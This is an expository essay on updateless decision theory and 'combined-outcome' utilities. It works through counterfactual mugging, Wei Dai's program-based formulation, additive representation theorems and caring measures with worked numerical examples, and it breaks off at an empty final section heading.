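# Combined-outcome decision problems in updateless decision theory

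## Worlds, policies and updateless choice

In a combined-outcome decision problem, an agent ranks lists of outcomes, each giving what happens in every possible world. On the ordinary approach, the agent values the outcome in each world separately and averages those values, weighted by probability. The idea comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), an account of rational choice that Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov developed on the discussion forum LessWrong. Wei Dai (2009) first stated UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which already allowed for preferences about what happens in all worlds together. The phrase "combined outcome" is informal and not an established term.

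### The ordinary picture

Someone about to take a long walk has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through this case with numbers. If we add a window, the case contains every notion needed for the rest of the subject.

A *world* is one complete way things might be, including everything that follows from the agent's choices there. This example has two worlds, one rainy and one dry. Each world has a *probability*, which most decision theorists interpret as the agent's confidence that it is the actual world. The *actions* are taking the umbrella and leaving it. An *observation* is the information the agent has when it chooses, including its memories. An *outcome* is what happens in a world that matters to the agent, and its *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent prefers it. The *expected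 utility* of a choice is the sum, over all worlds, of each world's probability times the utility of the choice's outcome there.

Suppose rain has probability 0.6, and the walker assigns utility 5 to staying dry with an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry without one. With no further information, taking the umbrella has expected utility 5, and leaving it has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

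If the walker looks out of the window first, there are two possible observations and two actions. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive, so there are four policies.

| Policy | Rainy world (probability 0.6) | Dry world (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Take it on seeing rain, otherwise leave it | 5 | 10 | 7 |
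| Leave it on seeing rain, otherwise take it | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Always leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The sizes of the utilities matter here, not only their order. If the walker assigned 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the ranking of the three outcomes would be the same, but without the window, leaving the umbrella at home would now be better (4.4 against 4). Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no decision.

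The averaging also rests on an assumption that is easy to miss. In the version that the statistician Leonard Savage made standard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it, an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes, and the agent values each outcome independently of the others. A dry, unencumbered walk counts for 10 in the dry world no matter what would have happened in the rain. (Savage's "states" are a little narrower than the worlds used here: they cover only what the agent has no control over.)

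### Two ways of using an observation

There are two procedures for getting from an observation to an action. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) describes the usual one, updating. The agent starts from a prior, the probabilities it had before the observation. It multiplies the prior probability of each world by the probability of the observation in that world, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility under these new probabilities. The walker who sees rain raises the probability of the rainy world to 1, compares utilities of 5 and 0, and takes the umbrella.

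An updateless agent keeps its prior probabilities and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under them. It then takes the action that policy assigns to the observation it receives. In the table, the best policy is to take the umbrella if the walker sees rain and leave it otherwise. A walker who follows this policy behaves exactly like one who updates.

An agent that never updates can still use the information it receives, as Wei Dai's example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The agent maximises its average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out, without updating. The probability q that it states after one red ball affects its score only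 in the orders that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the next ball is also red. So the agent chooses the q that maximises 4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q), which is q = 4/9. This is also the Bayesian answer, since four of the nine remaining balls are red.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2010) explains that the weights on the worlds never change, but worlds that the present choice cannot affect add only a constant to the total, so they do not change which option ranks highest. An observation still guides an updateless agent because it determines which entry in the policy the agent acts on.

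The two procedures often agree, but Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that choosing among policies can only help. An agent that chooses among policies can always pick the policy of acting as if it had updated, whereas an agent that updates cannot always act as the best policy requires. Soares and Fallenstein trace the approach to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing whole policies, and note a similar proposal by Christopher Meacham in 2010. Their argument is sound if success is measured from the standpoint of the prior, but the best-known example casts doubt on whether that is the right standpoint.

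### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines a visit from Omega, an honest being that can predict what people would do. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and it now asks the agent for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the toss, so it could not have bound itself beforehand, for example by signing a contract with a penalty for refusing. Nesov adds that the agent will never meet Omega again.

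Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, the agent knows that it is in the tails world, where paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. An agent that updates therefore refuses. An updateless agent pays.

The case is unusual because the agent pays $100 in the tails world, while the effect of its being an agent that pays appears in the heads world, where nobody asks it for anything. The agent's values are still ordinary. It assigns a number to what happens in each world and adds the two numbers, each weighted by one half. Wei Dai calculates the result this way, but swaps the sides of the coin and starts the agent off with $100, so that paying leaves it with $0 in one world and $10,100 in the other, while refusing leaves it with $100 in both. The averages are $5,050 and $100, and the difference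 is again $4,950.

The obvious objection to paying is that the coin has already landed. A commenter on Nesov's post correctly pointed out that the agent has lost the toss, there is no second round, and paying now does not raise its chance of getting $10,000. The standard reply is to imagine that the coin had landed the other way and Omega apologised, saying it would have paid $10,000 if the agent had been willing to give up $100. The agent would then wish it were the kind that pays, and before the toss the two outcomes were equally likely. I doubt anyone who feels the force of the objection will find this reply decisive, because it again judges the choice from before the toss.

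A symmetric variant puts more pressure on the agent that updates. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 on the other side. An agent that looks only at the world it is in refuses both times and ends with nothing, however the coin lands. An agent that follows the best policy ends with $9,900, however the coin lands. Here nobody can say that the payer made a sacrifice for the sake of a world that isn't real. (The variant does not settle the original case, where the payer in the tails world does end up poorer.)

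The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that causal decision theory, on which the agent counts only what its action would cause, recommends against paying. So does evidential decision theory, on which the agent treats its own action as evidence about the world. If the same offer were repeated, even the causal agent would have an ordinary reason to pay, since paying would improve its prospects in later rounds.

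Another commenter proposed a rival predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, then paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. The example shows how heavily updateless choice depends on the prior, but doesn't refute the approach. The agent never revises its prior, so a strange prior leads to permanently strange behaviour.

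*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure that requires only an opponent who understands the player, not a perfect predictor. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by being accurate, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. If Alice draws Low and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show Low cards, a hidden card must be High, so when she draws High, Bob says 1 and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she hides both cards, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents in each world. When Alice hides a Low card, she therefore loses 25 cents to save 75 cents in the world where she draws High, even though she already knows she is not in that world.

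Blackmail has a similar structure. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can release a virus that will cost an agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only when sure that the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so an agent that updates pays, and the researcher, foreseeing this, attacks. An agent with a policy of refusing never observes a release, because the researcher knows it would not pay if it did.

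### Single-world problems

It is possible to say fairly exactly when none of this matters. Suppose the agent makes one observation in each world. Write P(w) for the prior probability of world w, and u(w, π) for the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows policy π. The expected utility of the policy is then

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × u(w, π), summed over all worlds w.

Now suppose that what happens in a world depends only on the action the agent takes on the observation it makes there. Then the agent can group the worlds by observation, and the total splits into one sum per observation. The only action in the sum for "rain" is the one the agent takes on seeing rain, so the agent can find the best policy by maximising each sum separately. Dividing a sum by the prior probability of its observation gives the expected utility after updating, and dividing by a positive number doesn't change which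 action is best. So updating and policy choice agree on every observation with positive probability.

In a *single-world problem*, the agent can choose what to do on each observation separately, considering only the worlds in which it makes that observation. The umbrella and the urn are both single-world problems. Counterfactual mugging is not, because the utility in the heads world depends on what the agent does when Omega asks for money, and Omega asks only in the tails world. If the agent updates on tails, it drops the heads term from the sum even though its choice still affects that term. In the card game the dependence goes further, since what Alice gains or loses by hiding a Low card depends on what she would have done with a High one.

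AlephNeil reaches much the same boundary for agents that act several times. If the agent forgets nothing, and the only other influence on events is chance, it can update as it goes and work backwards from the last move. If its total payoff is also a sum of amounts earned move by move, each observation becomes a separate problem. This no longer holds if the agent forgets, because it may then be unable to tell two occasions apart and have to act alike on both. It also no longer holds if the problem includes what AlephNeil calls "telepathic robots", mechanisms such as Omega whose behaviour depends on the agent's strategy whether or not the agent has carried it out. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* defines the wider class of problems that UDT is meant for by their payoffs, which may depend on what the agent would do given any input, including inputs it never gets.

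Choosing a policy in advance has its own drawback. *Embedded Agency* points out that acting as an earlier self would have committed to act makes sense only if that earlier self could foresee every situation, but a realistic agent sometimes has to think of possibilities that were not in its prior.

All the examples so far assume that the agent values each world separately and adds up the results. This holds even in the Omega example, where the agent's choice in one world has consequences in another. But an agent might also care about how the worlds compare. It might, for instance, want the same thing to happen in all of them. The value of an outcome in one world then depends on the outcomes in the others, so the agent cannot choose its response to each observation separately, even when no predictor is involved. This raises the questions of whether such an agent still has probabilities in any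 useful sense and what it should do when it learns something.

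## Utility over what happens in every world at once

An agent that cares how the worlds compare needs a utility function defined on the outcomes in all of them together. If there are n worlds and the agent follows policy π, some outcome oᵢ happens in each world i. The list F(π) = (o₁, ..., oₙ) is the *combined outcome* of π. A utility function U assigns a number to each combined outcome, and the agent follows the available policy with the highest U(F(π)).

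This definition contains no probabilities. The walker with a window still fits it. The policy of taking the umbrella only on seeing rain has the combined outcome (dry with an umbrella, dry without one), and U assigns that list the number 7. The 7 comes from 0.6 × u(o₁) + 0.4 × u(o₂), which has one term for the rainy world and one for the dry world. A utility over combined outcomes is *separable* if it is a sum of this kind,

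U(o₁, ..., oₙ) = f₁(o₁) + ... + fₙ(oₙ),

where each term depends on what happens in a single world. The walker's probabilities are inside the terms: f₁ is 0.6 times u.

A general U takes far more numbers to specify than a separable one. For ten worlds with three possible outcomes each, a separable utility needs 30 numbers, while a general U may need a separate number for each of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lists of outcomes. But if the agent knows which combined outcome each policy leads to, only the order of these numbers matters, because the agent picks the highest-ranked list it can get.

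Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014), short for Simple Updateless Decision Theory, sets out the separable case in full, with a function that gives the outcome for each world and policy, a prior over the worlds, and a utility function on single outcomes. Replacing the prior and the utility function with one function U on lists of outcomes gives the combined-outcome setting.

A commenter asked what happens if Omega tosses a coin only because of something the agent did, since the list of worlds seems to assume that every coin has already landed. One solution is to let each world specify how every coin would land if tossed. Another commenter objected that a person might not care about worlds he doesn't live in, and would then refuse to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. Fallenstein replied that the agent's values are part of the problem and that it isn't the decision theory's job to constrain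 them, which also applies to U.

### Programs and execution histories

Wei Dai's original version, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes worlds as computer programs. The agent is a program, S, that receives its observation as an input X and returns an output Y. The universe is a larger program that runs S as a subroutine. The agent's choice of Y on input X determines what every program that calls S on X receives, and therefore how the rest of that program runs. The choice also affects programs that contain no copy of S but have another routine that always gives the same answers.

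The agent may not know which program its universe is, so it needs preferences about a series of programs, P₁, P₂, and so on. Running a program produces an *execution history*, a record of everything that happens in it. Wei Dai notes that if the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function on single histories can represent those preferences. In the general case, he uses a utility function on vectors ⟨E₁, E₂, ...⟩, where each Eᵢ is a history of Pᵢ. Such a vector is a combined outcome, though Wei Dai does not use the phrase.

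An agent with a program's full source code may still be unable to work out everything the program will do. Wei Dai therefore assumes the agent has a subroutine called a "mathematical intuition". For each output the agent might return, the subroutine gives a probability distribution over vectors of histories. The agent returns the output with the highest expected U. Wei Dai calls expected utility a placeholder until someone finds the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

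His program for counterfactual mugging shows how the agent uses its mathematical intuition. In the world where Omega asks for money, the program calls S and subtracts $100 if S answers that it will pay, so the agent can tell the result from the code. In the other world, the program calls a separate routine that predicts S, and the agent has to estimate how accurate that routine is. Suppose the agent thinks the routine would predict payment with probability p if it pays and q if it refuses. Paying then adds 0.5 × $10,000 × (p − q) in the world with the predictor and costs 0.5 × $100 in the world where Omega asks, so paying is better if p exceeds q by more than one percentage point.

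McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates all this as a formal definition. For each program there is a set of histories that it might produce, as far as the algorithm or its writers know. U takes a vector E with one history from each set. The mathematical intuition becomes a function M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would have exactly the histories in E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For a fixed X and Y these probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm returns the Y that maximises

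EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over all vectors E.

McAllister also defines Wei Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, in which M takes a whole mapping from inputs to outputs instead of one input and one output. M only has to contain enough information to assign the probabilities, and need not have access to the programs' source code. The definition leaves open how M works because Wei Dai never explains it.

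M gives the probability that all the programs would run in a certain way, given a particular choice. An agent that could work out every program completely would assign probability 1 to a single vector for each output, and the formula would reduce to picking the output whose vector has the highest U. M is not a prior over worlds. It doesn't give the probability that P₁ rather than P₂ is the real universe, so any weight the agent gives one world over another has to be in U. In counterfactual mugging, the two weights of 1/2 for the coin belong to U, and p and q belong to M.

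Wei Dai's last example goes further by assuming the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. An agent that accepts this has preferences over all of mathematics, and it cannot interpret the weight it gives to a structure as the probability that the structure is real, because all of them are real. Wei Dai suggests this as the default setting for a general decision theory, but admits that it would require solving the problem of mathematical uncertainty and translating vague human preferences into preferences about mathematical objects.

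### Utilities without probabilities

The phrase "combined outcome" comes from a comment by Slepnev on *Complete Class* (Abram Demski, 2018), a post about a family of theorems that Demski presents as a foundation for Bayesian decision theory. Slepnev proposed assuming that agents have no probabilities, only utility functions over combined outcomes, which he defined as combinations of outcomes in all possible worlds. He added that these agents need no separate rule for learning because they just follow UDT. He had used this setting to study how several agents could merge into one.

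Demski answered that the setting was more general than his own. He wanted to get to it eventually, but first he wanted to understand "more classical preference structures" and "break things one at a time". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies several versions of UDT, again for agents that maximise expected utility.

Later in the thread, Slepnev called his version "just a simpler way to think about things" and suggested that Demski was overestimating how useful probabilities are. His version is simpler in that it uses one function instead of two. But it also has no counterpart to M, so it suits problems where the agent already knows the combined outcome of every policy. To describe a problem with an imperfect predictor, one has to add the probabilities back.

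### Savage's acts

A combined outcome specifies one outcome for each world, so it has the same form as an act in Savage's theory, which is a function from worlds to outcomes.

The combined-outcome setting differs from Savage's in two ways. Savage's agent chooses the act itself, and nothing it does affects the state. In the combined-outcome setting, the agent chooses a policy, and the list contains whatever outcomes result, including those that come about through a predictor in a world where the agent never acts. Savage also places conditions on the ranking of acts, while a combined-outcome agent may rank the lists in any order. Gaifman and Liu explain in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* that any ranking that meets Savage's conditions determines a probability distribution over the states and an assignment of utilities.

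Savage requires the agent to rank every act, including those that pair a state with an outcome that could not occur in it. The walker would have to rank an act that keeps him dry in a downpour with no umbrella. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some consider such nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result. A combined-outcome agent can choose without ranking them, because it only has to compare the lists that its policies can produce. However, whether U is separable can depend on which lists it covers.

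### The matching agent

The simplest agent with a non-separable utility lives in two worlds. In each world the outcome is either a or b, and the agent wants the outcomes to match:

U(a, a) = U(b, b) = 1, and U(a, b) = U(b, a) = 0.

Suppose there were functions f₁ and f₂ with U(x, y) = f₁(x) + f₂(y) for every list. The two matching lists give f₁(a) + f₂(a) = 1 and f₁(b) + f₂(b) = 1, which add to 2. The two non-matching lists give f₁(a) + f₂(b) = 0 and f₁(b) + f₂(a) = 0, which add to 0. But both totals are f₁(a) + f₁(b) + f₂(a) + f₂(b), which can't equal both 2 and 0, so no such functions exist. Since f₁ and f₂ were arbitrary, no choice of probabilities and utilities will reproduce U.

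Rescaling the matching agent's utility can't turn it into a sum either. It does work for some other utilities. If an agent values the product of two positive amounts of money, one in each world, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the matching agent prefers (a, a) to (b, a), so any sum with the same ranking would need f₁(a) to be greater than f₁(b). The agent also prefers (b, b) to (a, b), so the sum would also need f₁(b) to be greater than f₁(a), which is a contradiction.

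The proof uses all four lists. If the second world's outcome were always a, the agent would only compare (a, a) with (b, a), and a sum could represent its preferences. A single choice from all four lists would not rule out a sum either, because an agent that picks (a, a) might simply like a in both worlds. Ruling out a sum takes several choices, in which the matching agent picks a in the first world when the second has a, and b when the second has b.

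Wei Dai (2009), in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, discusses a closely related case. Someone offers the agent an apple in one transparent box, an orange in another, and an opaque box whose contents depend on a coin toss. An agent can have a reason to choose the opaque box even if its preferences about one world are independent of what happens in others, though Wei Dai first thought otherwise. For example, it might value an apple at 1 and an orange at 0 if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Adding the two values, an opaque box with an apple on heads and an orange on tails is worth 2, and each transparent box is worth 1. Independence does rule out preferring both mixed pairs (different fruits on heads and tails) to both matching pairs (the same fruit on each). The matching agent has the opposite preference, which the same argument rules out.

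A commenter offered the everyday counterexample of a person who wants a Nintendo if he has a Nintendo game and a PlayStation if he has a PlayStation game. Wei Dai replied that the console and the game are in the same world, so the utility of that world can depend on how they go together. The matching agent is odder because it cares whether something that happens fits with something that would have happened.

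An agent with a non-separable utility also needs M to give joint probabilities for the outcomes in all worlds, since separate probabilities for each world may not determine its expected utility. Suppose that, for some policy, M gives probability one half to (a, a) and one half to (b, b). The matching agent's expected utility is 1. If M instead gives one half to (a, b) and one half to (b, a), it is 0. In both cases the outcome in each world is a with probability one half, so a separable utility would have the same expected value.

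### Joint consequences and joint preferences

The matching agent's choices depend on each other because of what it wants, but in other problems the dependence comes from how the worlds work. A problem has *joint consequences* if the outcome in some world depends on choices made at more than one observation, by more than one copy of the agent, or by more than one agent. This report distinguishes joint consequences from non-separable utility for convenience, and the distinction is not an established one.

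Wei Dai made a similar distinction before he stated UDT. His *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) considers an agent that doesn't know where in the world it is. If what happens at one location physically affects another, a choice at one location has no well-defined consequences of its own. The consequences at one location also have no well-defined utility of their own if the agent's preferences about them depend on what happens at the other.

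In his example, someone copies a sleeping person, and the original and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A delivers vaccine A, button B delivers vaccine B, and button C delivers vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The aim is for at least one of them to receive a vaccine that works, so both should press C. Getting vaccine A has no utility by itself, because either of them would rather have B if they knew the other had received A.

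This is a case of joint preferences if the utility function ranges over the two rooms. But if it ranges over the worlds "only A works" and "only B works", the utility is separable. Pressing C succeeds in both worlds, and pressing A or B succeeds in one. The problem then has joint consequences, since what happens in each world depends on two copies.

| | Separable utility | Non-separable utility |
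|---|---|---|
| Each world's outcome depends on one choice | The walker with a window; counterfactual mugging | The matching agent, if it sees which world it is in and then picks a or b |
| Joint consequences | Alice's card game; the vaccine buttons | An agent that Omega asks for $100 on both sides of the coin, and that only wants to be equally rich in both worlds |

Counterfactual mugging is in the same cell as the umbrella because it involves only one choice, whereas Alice's loss with a High card depends on what she does with both cards.

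*SUDT* includes a much larger example of joint consequences. Omega puts a million people with the same utility function in separate rooms and tosses a coin that lands heads one time in a thousand. On heads, it asks everyone to say "heads" or "tails", and things go well only if they all say "heads". On tails, it asks one person at random, and things go well only if that person says "tails". If everyone is disposed to say "heads", the chance of a good outcome is 0.001. If k ≥ 1 people are disposed to say "tails", the chance is 0.999 × k/1,000,000, so the best policy is for everyone to say "tails". The outcome on heads depends on a million choices, but the utility is still an ordinary weighted sum.

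An agent can sometimes make its choices separately even when each one affects more than one world. When Omega asks for $100 on both sides of the coin, paying on heads costs $100 in one world and adds $10,000 in the other, whatever the agent does on tails. An agent that adds up money can therefore settle each choice separately. The agent in the last cell of the table has to consider its whole policy. Paying on both sides or refusing on both leaves it equally rich in the two worlds, but paying on heads alone does not, so it should pay on heads only if it will also pay on tails.

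The two kinds of jointness can produce the same ranking of policies. For example, an agent might see a fair coin land and then choose a or b. A predictor gives it a prize worth 1, however the coin lands, if its policy chooses the same action on heads and tails. The agent values each world separately and averages the results. Its two matching policies have expected utility 1 and its two non-matching policies have 0, just as they do for the matching agent. But if the predictor stops giving prizes, only the matching agent still has a reason to choose the same action on heads and tails.

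## When such a utility splits into probabilities and values

If every term in a separable utility is a probability times a utility, the agent maximises expected utility, as in classical decision theory. But nobody observes the terms directly, and the agent has only a ranking of combined outcomes. We need a theorem to tell when a sum reproduces that ranking, and a further assumption to infer probabilities from the sum.

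### The sure-thing principle and the independence axiom

Write x ≽ y if the agent likes x at least as much as y. Savage's *sure-thing principle* covers pairs of combined outcomes that agree in some worlds. The agent's preference between them must not depend on what the shared outcomes are. With three worlds, and agreement in the third,

(x₁, x₂, c) ≽ (y₁, y₂, c) if and only if (x₁, x₂, d) ≽ (y₁, y₂, d),

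and similarly for every other world. Any separable utility obeys the principle, because the shared term cancels. The matching agent violates it, because what it prefers in one world depends on the outcome in the other. The condition turns up in many fields, and Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, lists several other names for it, including strong separability and preferential independence.

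The *independence axiom* of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern is about lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities. For any lotteries p, q and r, and any chance α above 0 and up to 1,

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

The independence axiom implies, for example, that someone who prefers an apple to an orange should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and a pear to a coin toss between an orange and a pear. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises the expected value of some utility function if it obeys this axiom and three others: it can compare any two lotteries, its preferences are transitive, and small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference.

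Unlike the sure-thing principle, the axiom assumes numerical probabilities. A combined-outcome agent can obey the axiom and violate the principle. When the prizes of a lottery are whole lists of outcomes, the matching agent maximises expected utility and so obeys the axiom. It violates the axiom when the branches of the lottery are the worlds themselves. Suppose a fair coin decides which of its two worlds is actual. The matching agent is indifferent between a on both sides of the coin and b on both sides, so by the axiom it should be just as happy with a on one side and b on the other, but it prefers either matching pair.

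### From a ranking to a sum

Gerard Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) gives conditions under which an agent that obeys the sure-thing principle ranks lists of outcomes by a sum. Wakker proves a slightly more general version. The agent must be able to compare any two lists, its preferences must not go in circles, and small changes in the outcomes must not make them jump. The possible outcomes in each world must form a continuum, as amounts of money do. In at least three worlds, some change of outcome must affect the ranking. If the agent also obeys the sure-thing principle, there are continuous functions f₁, ..., fₙ such that it always prefers the list with the larger total f₁(o₁) + ... + fₙ(oₙ). This is called an *additive representation*. The functions are unique up to multiplying all of them by the same positive number and adding a constant to each.

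Like Savage's theorem, this one assumes that the agent ranks every list, so it may not apply to an agent that ranks only the lists it can reach, even if that agent meets all the other conditions.

With only two worlds, the sure-thing principle is too weak. Take an agent that gets x dollars in one world and y dollars in the other, with

U(x, y) = x + y + min(x, y),

so that it counts the smaller amount twice. This agent cares how the worlds compare. Yet it always prefers more money in either world, whatever happens in the other, and with two worlds the principle asks for nothing else. It is indifferent between (0, 4) and (1, 2), which both have utility 4, and between (1, 8) and (3, 4), which both have utility 10. If a sum gave the same ranking, then

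f₁(0) + f₂(4) = f₁(1) + f₂(2), and
f₁(1) + f₂(8) = f₁(3) + f₂(4).

Adding the two equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves f₁(0) + f₂(8) = f₁(3) + f₂(2). The agent would then have to be indifferent between (0, 8) and (3, 2), but (0, 8) has utility 8 and (3, 2) has utility 7.

The extra condition for two worlds, called the Thomsen condition, is that indifference in two comparisons of this pattern implies indifference in the third. Wakker proves that adding this condition is sufficient. With a third world the condition is unnecessary, because the sure-thing principle then applies to trade-offs between two worlds while the third stays fixed. If the same agent also receives money in a third world and counts the smallest of the three amounts twice, it prefers (1, 8, 0) to (4, 4, 0), by 9 to 8, but prefers (4, 4, 10) to (1, 8, 10), by 22 to 20. Only the shared amount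 has changed, so the agent now violates the sure-thing principle.

Most problems in the literature on updateless decision theory have only a handful of outcomes. Gonzales points out that the standard theorems exclude discrete variables. They require solvability, which means that outcomes vary finely enough for a small change to turn near indifference into exact indifference. According to *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, the sure-thing principle guarantees that the utility is a sum over components only if at least three components are solvable, or two if the agent also meets the Thomsen condition.

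Wakker gives an example of a ranking that obeys the sure-thing principle but can't be represented by a sum of utilities, one for each world. In effect, an agent grades the outcome in each of three worlds as −1, 0 or 1 and adds the grades, counting the third world five times. It breaks one kind of tie by preferring (1, 0, z) to (0, 1, z) for every z. All three worlds matter to the ranking. The agent is indifferent between (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and between (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). If a sum represented the ranking, adding the equations for these two indifferences, as before, would show that the agent is also indifferent between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but it prefers the first.

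The conditions that suffice for finite cases form an infinite list of cancellation rules like these, so there is no straightforward way to test them all. A particular finite ranking is easier to test, because each preference is a linear inequality in the unknown numbers fᵢ(o), and a computer can check whether these inequalities have a solution.

### From a sum to probabilities

Suppose a sum Σ fᵢ(oᵢ) reproduces the agent's ranking. If some world contributes 5 to the total, that could be a probability of 0.5 times a value of 10, or 0.25 times 20. The agent would choose the same way in either case, because only the product enters the total. The same holds for any positive weights q₁, ..., qₙ that add up to 1. If we define uᵢ = fᵢ / qᵢ, the expected utility Σ qᵢ × uᵢ(oᵢ) equals the original sum.

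The walker with the umbrella has two very different descriptions that lead to the same decisions:

| | Rainy world, umbrella | Rainy world, wet | Dry world, umbrella | Dry world, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if rain has probability 0.6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Utility if rain has probability 0.2 | 15 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Contribution to the total, either way | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In the second row, the walker thinks rain is unlikely but minds it a great deal. Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* gives a foundation within Savage's framework for such agents, whose utilities depend on the event and whose probabilities are therefore not unique. Health insurance is an everyday example, since illness may raise or lower the value of money to a person.

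David Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, runs into the same problem when he tries to define probabilities as betting odds. He asks whether someone would rather have one dollar if there is no hyperinflation in the next ten years or ten dollars if there is. Someone who takes the one dollar may still think hyperinflation quite likely, but expect ten dollars to buy almost nothing if it happens. Matolcsi's best remedy is to bet with a prize whose value doesn't vary, such as a happy planet appearing somewhere far away. He thinks even this fails for some questions, like how many alien civilisations exist, because another happy planet might be worth less in a universe that already has plenty.

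Savage gets definite probabilities by assuming that the same outcome has the same value in every world, so that fᵢ(o) = pᵢ × u(o). If replacing one outcome with another adds 3 to the total in one world and 2 in a second, the probabilities of the two worlds are in the ratio 3 to 2. Wakker turns the assumption into a condition on preferences. If getting γ instead of δ makes up for at least as much as getting α instead of β in one world, it must not make up for less in any other world. With the usual requirements of completeness, transitivity and continuity, this condition yields a single utility function and a unique set of probabilities, even with only two worlds.

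The method needs at least two outcomes that can occur in both worlds, but the walker's worlds share only one, staying dry with an umbrella. To recover the 0.6 probability of rain, we have to ask how much he would value staying dry in the rain *without* an umbrella. If that would contribute 6, leaving the umbrella at home adds 3 in the rainy world and 2 in the dry one, which gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. So the probability depends on one of the impossible combinations that critics of Savage complain about.

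Preferences can also meet Wakker's condition when the assumption behind it is false. If everything, good or bad, matters twice as much to someone in one world as in another, his preferences still meet the condition, and the method counts his extra concern for that world as extra probability.

Whether this is a defect depends on what probabilities are. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) describes an orthodox view that probabilities only represent preferences and don't exist separately from them. On that view, it makes no sense to ask which row of the table describes the walker's real beliefs. Easwaran prefers to take probabilities and utilities as given and work out what preferences they require. On his approach, the two rows describe people with different beliefs who behave alike.

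### Caring measures

If outcomes can have different values in different worlds, we can still give each world a weight, but that weight may not be a belief. It can instead be read as a *caring measure*, which is how much the agent cares about what happens in that world. Scott Garrabrant reads all probabilities this way in *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*. If a coin has a 90% chance of heads, he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands tails.

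In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers four readings of the weights. They could be beliefs about which world is real or, if all worlds are real, beliefs about which one the agent is in. They could measure how real each world is. Or all worlds could be real, and the weights could measure how much the agent cares about each. He objects that the weights are arbitrary under every reading. They are supposed to describe an agent that has observed nothing, but any particular set of weights contains information, and he sees no good account of where that information came from. He leans towards the last reading because arbitrariness is less of a problem there, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admits that this reading adds another hard problem to the existing ones about values.

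A commenter asked why, in that case, he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out the way he wants. Wei Dai answered that people don't have such values, and asked whether the commenter would start spending all his money on lottery tickets if someone proved to him that every possible world is real. This seems right about most people. But it still means that an agent with a strange caring measure makes no mistake by its own standards, which is harder to accept when the weights are supposed to serve as beliefs. Garrabrant considers a version of this worry, that people with different beliefs could never be wrong and would merely care differently, and argues that his view doesn't imply this.

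A caring measure still requires the agent's utility to be separable, meaning a sum with one term for each world, but it applies whether or not outcomes keep their value from world to world. The matching agent has no caring measure in this sense, because its utility has no separate term for each world to weight.

### The complete class argument

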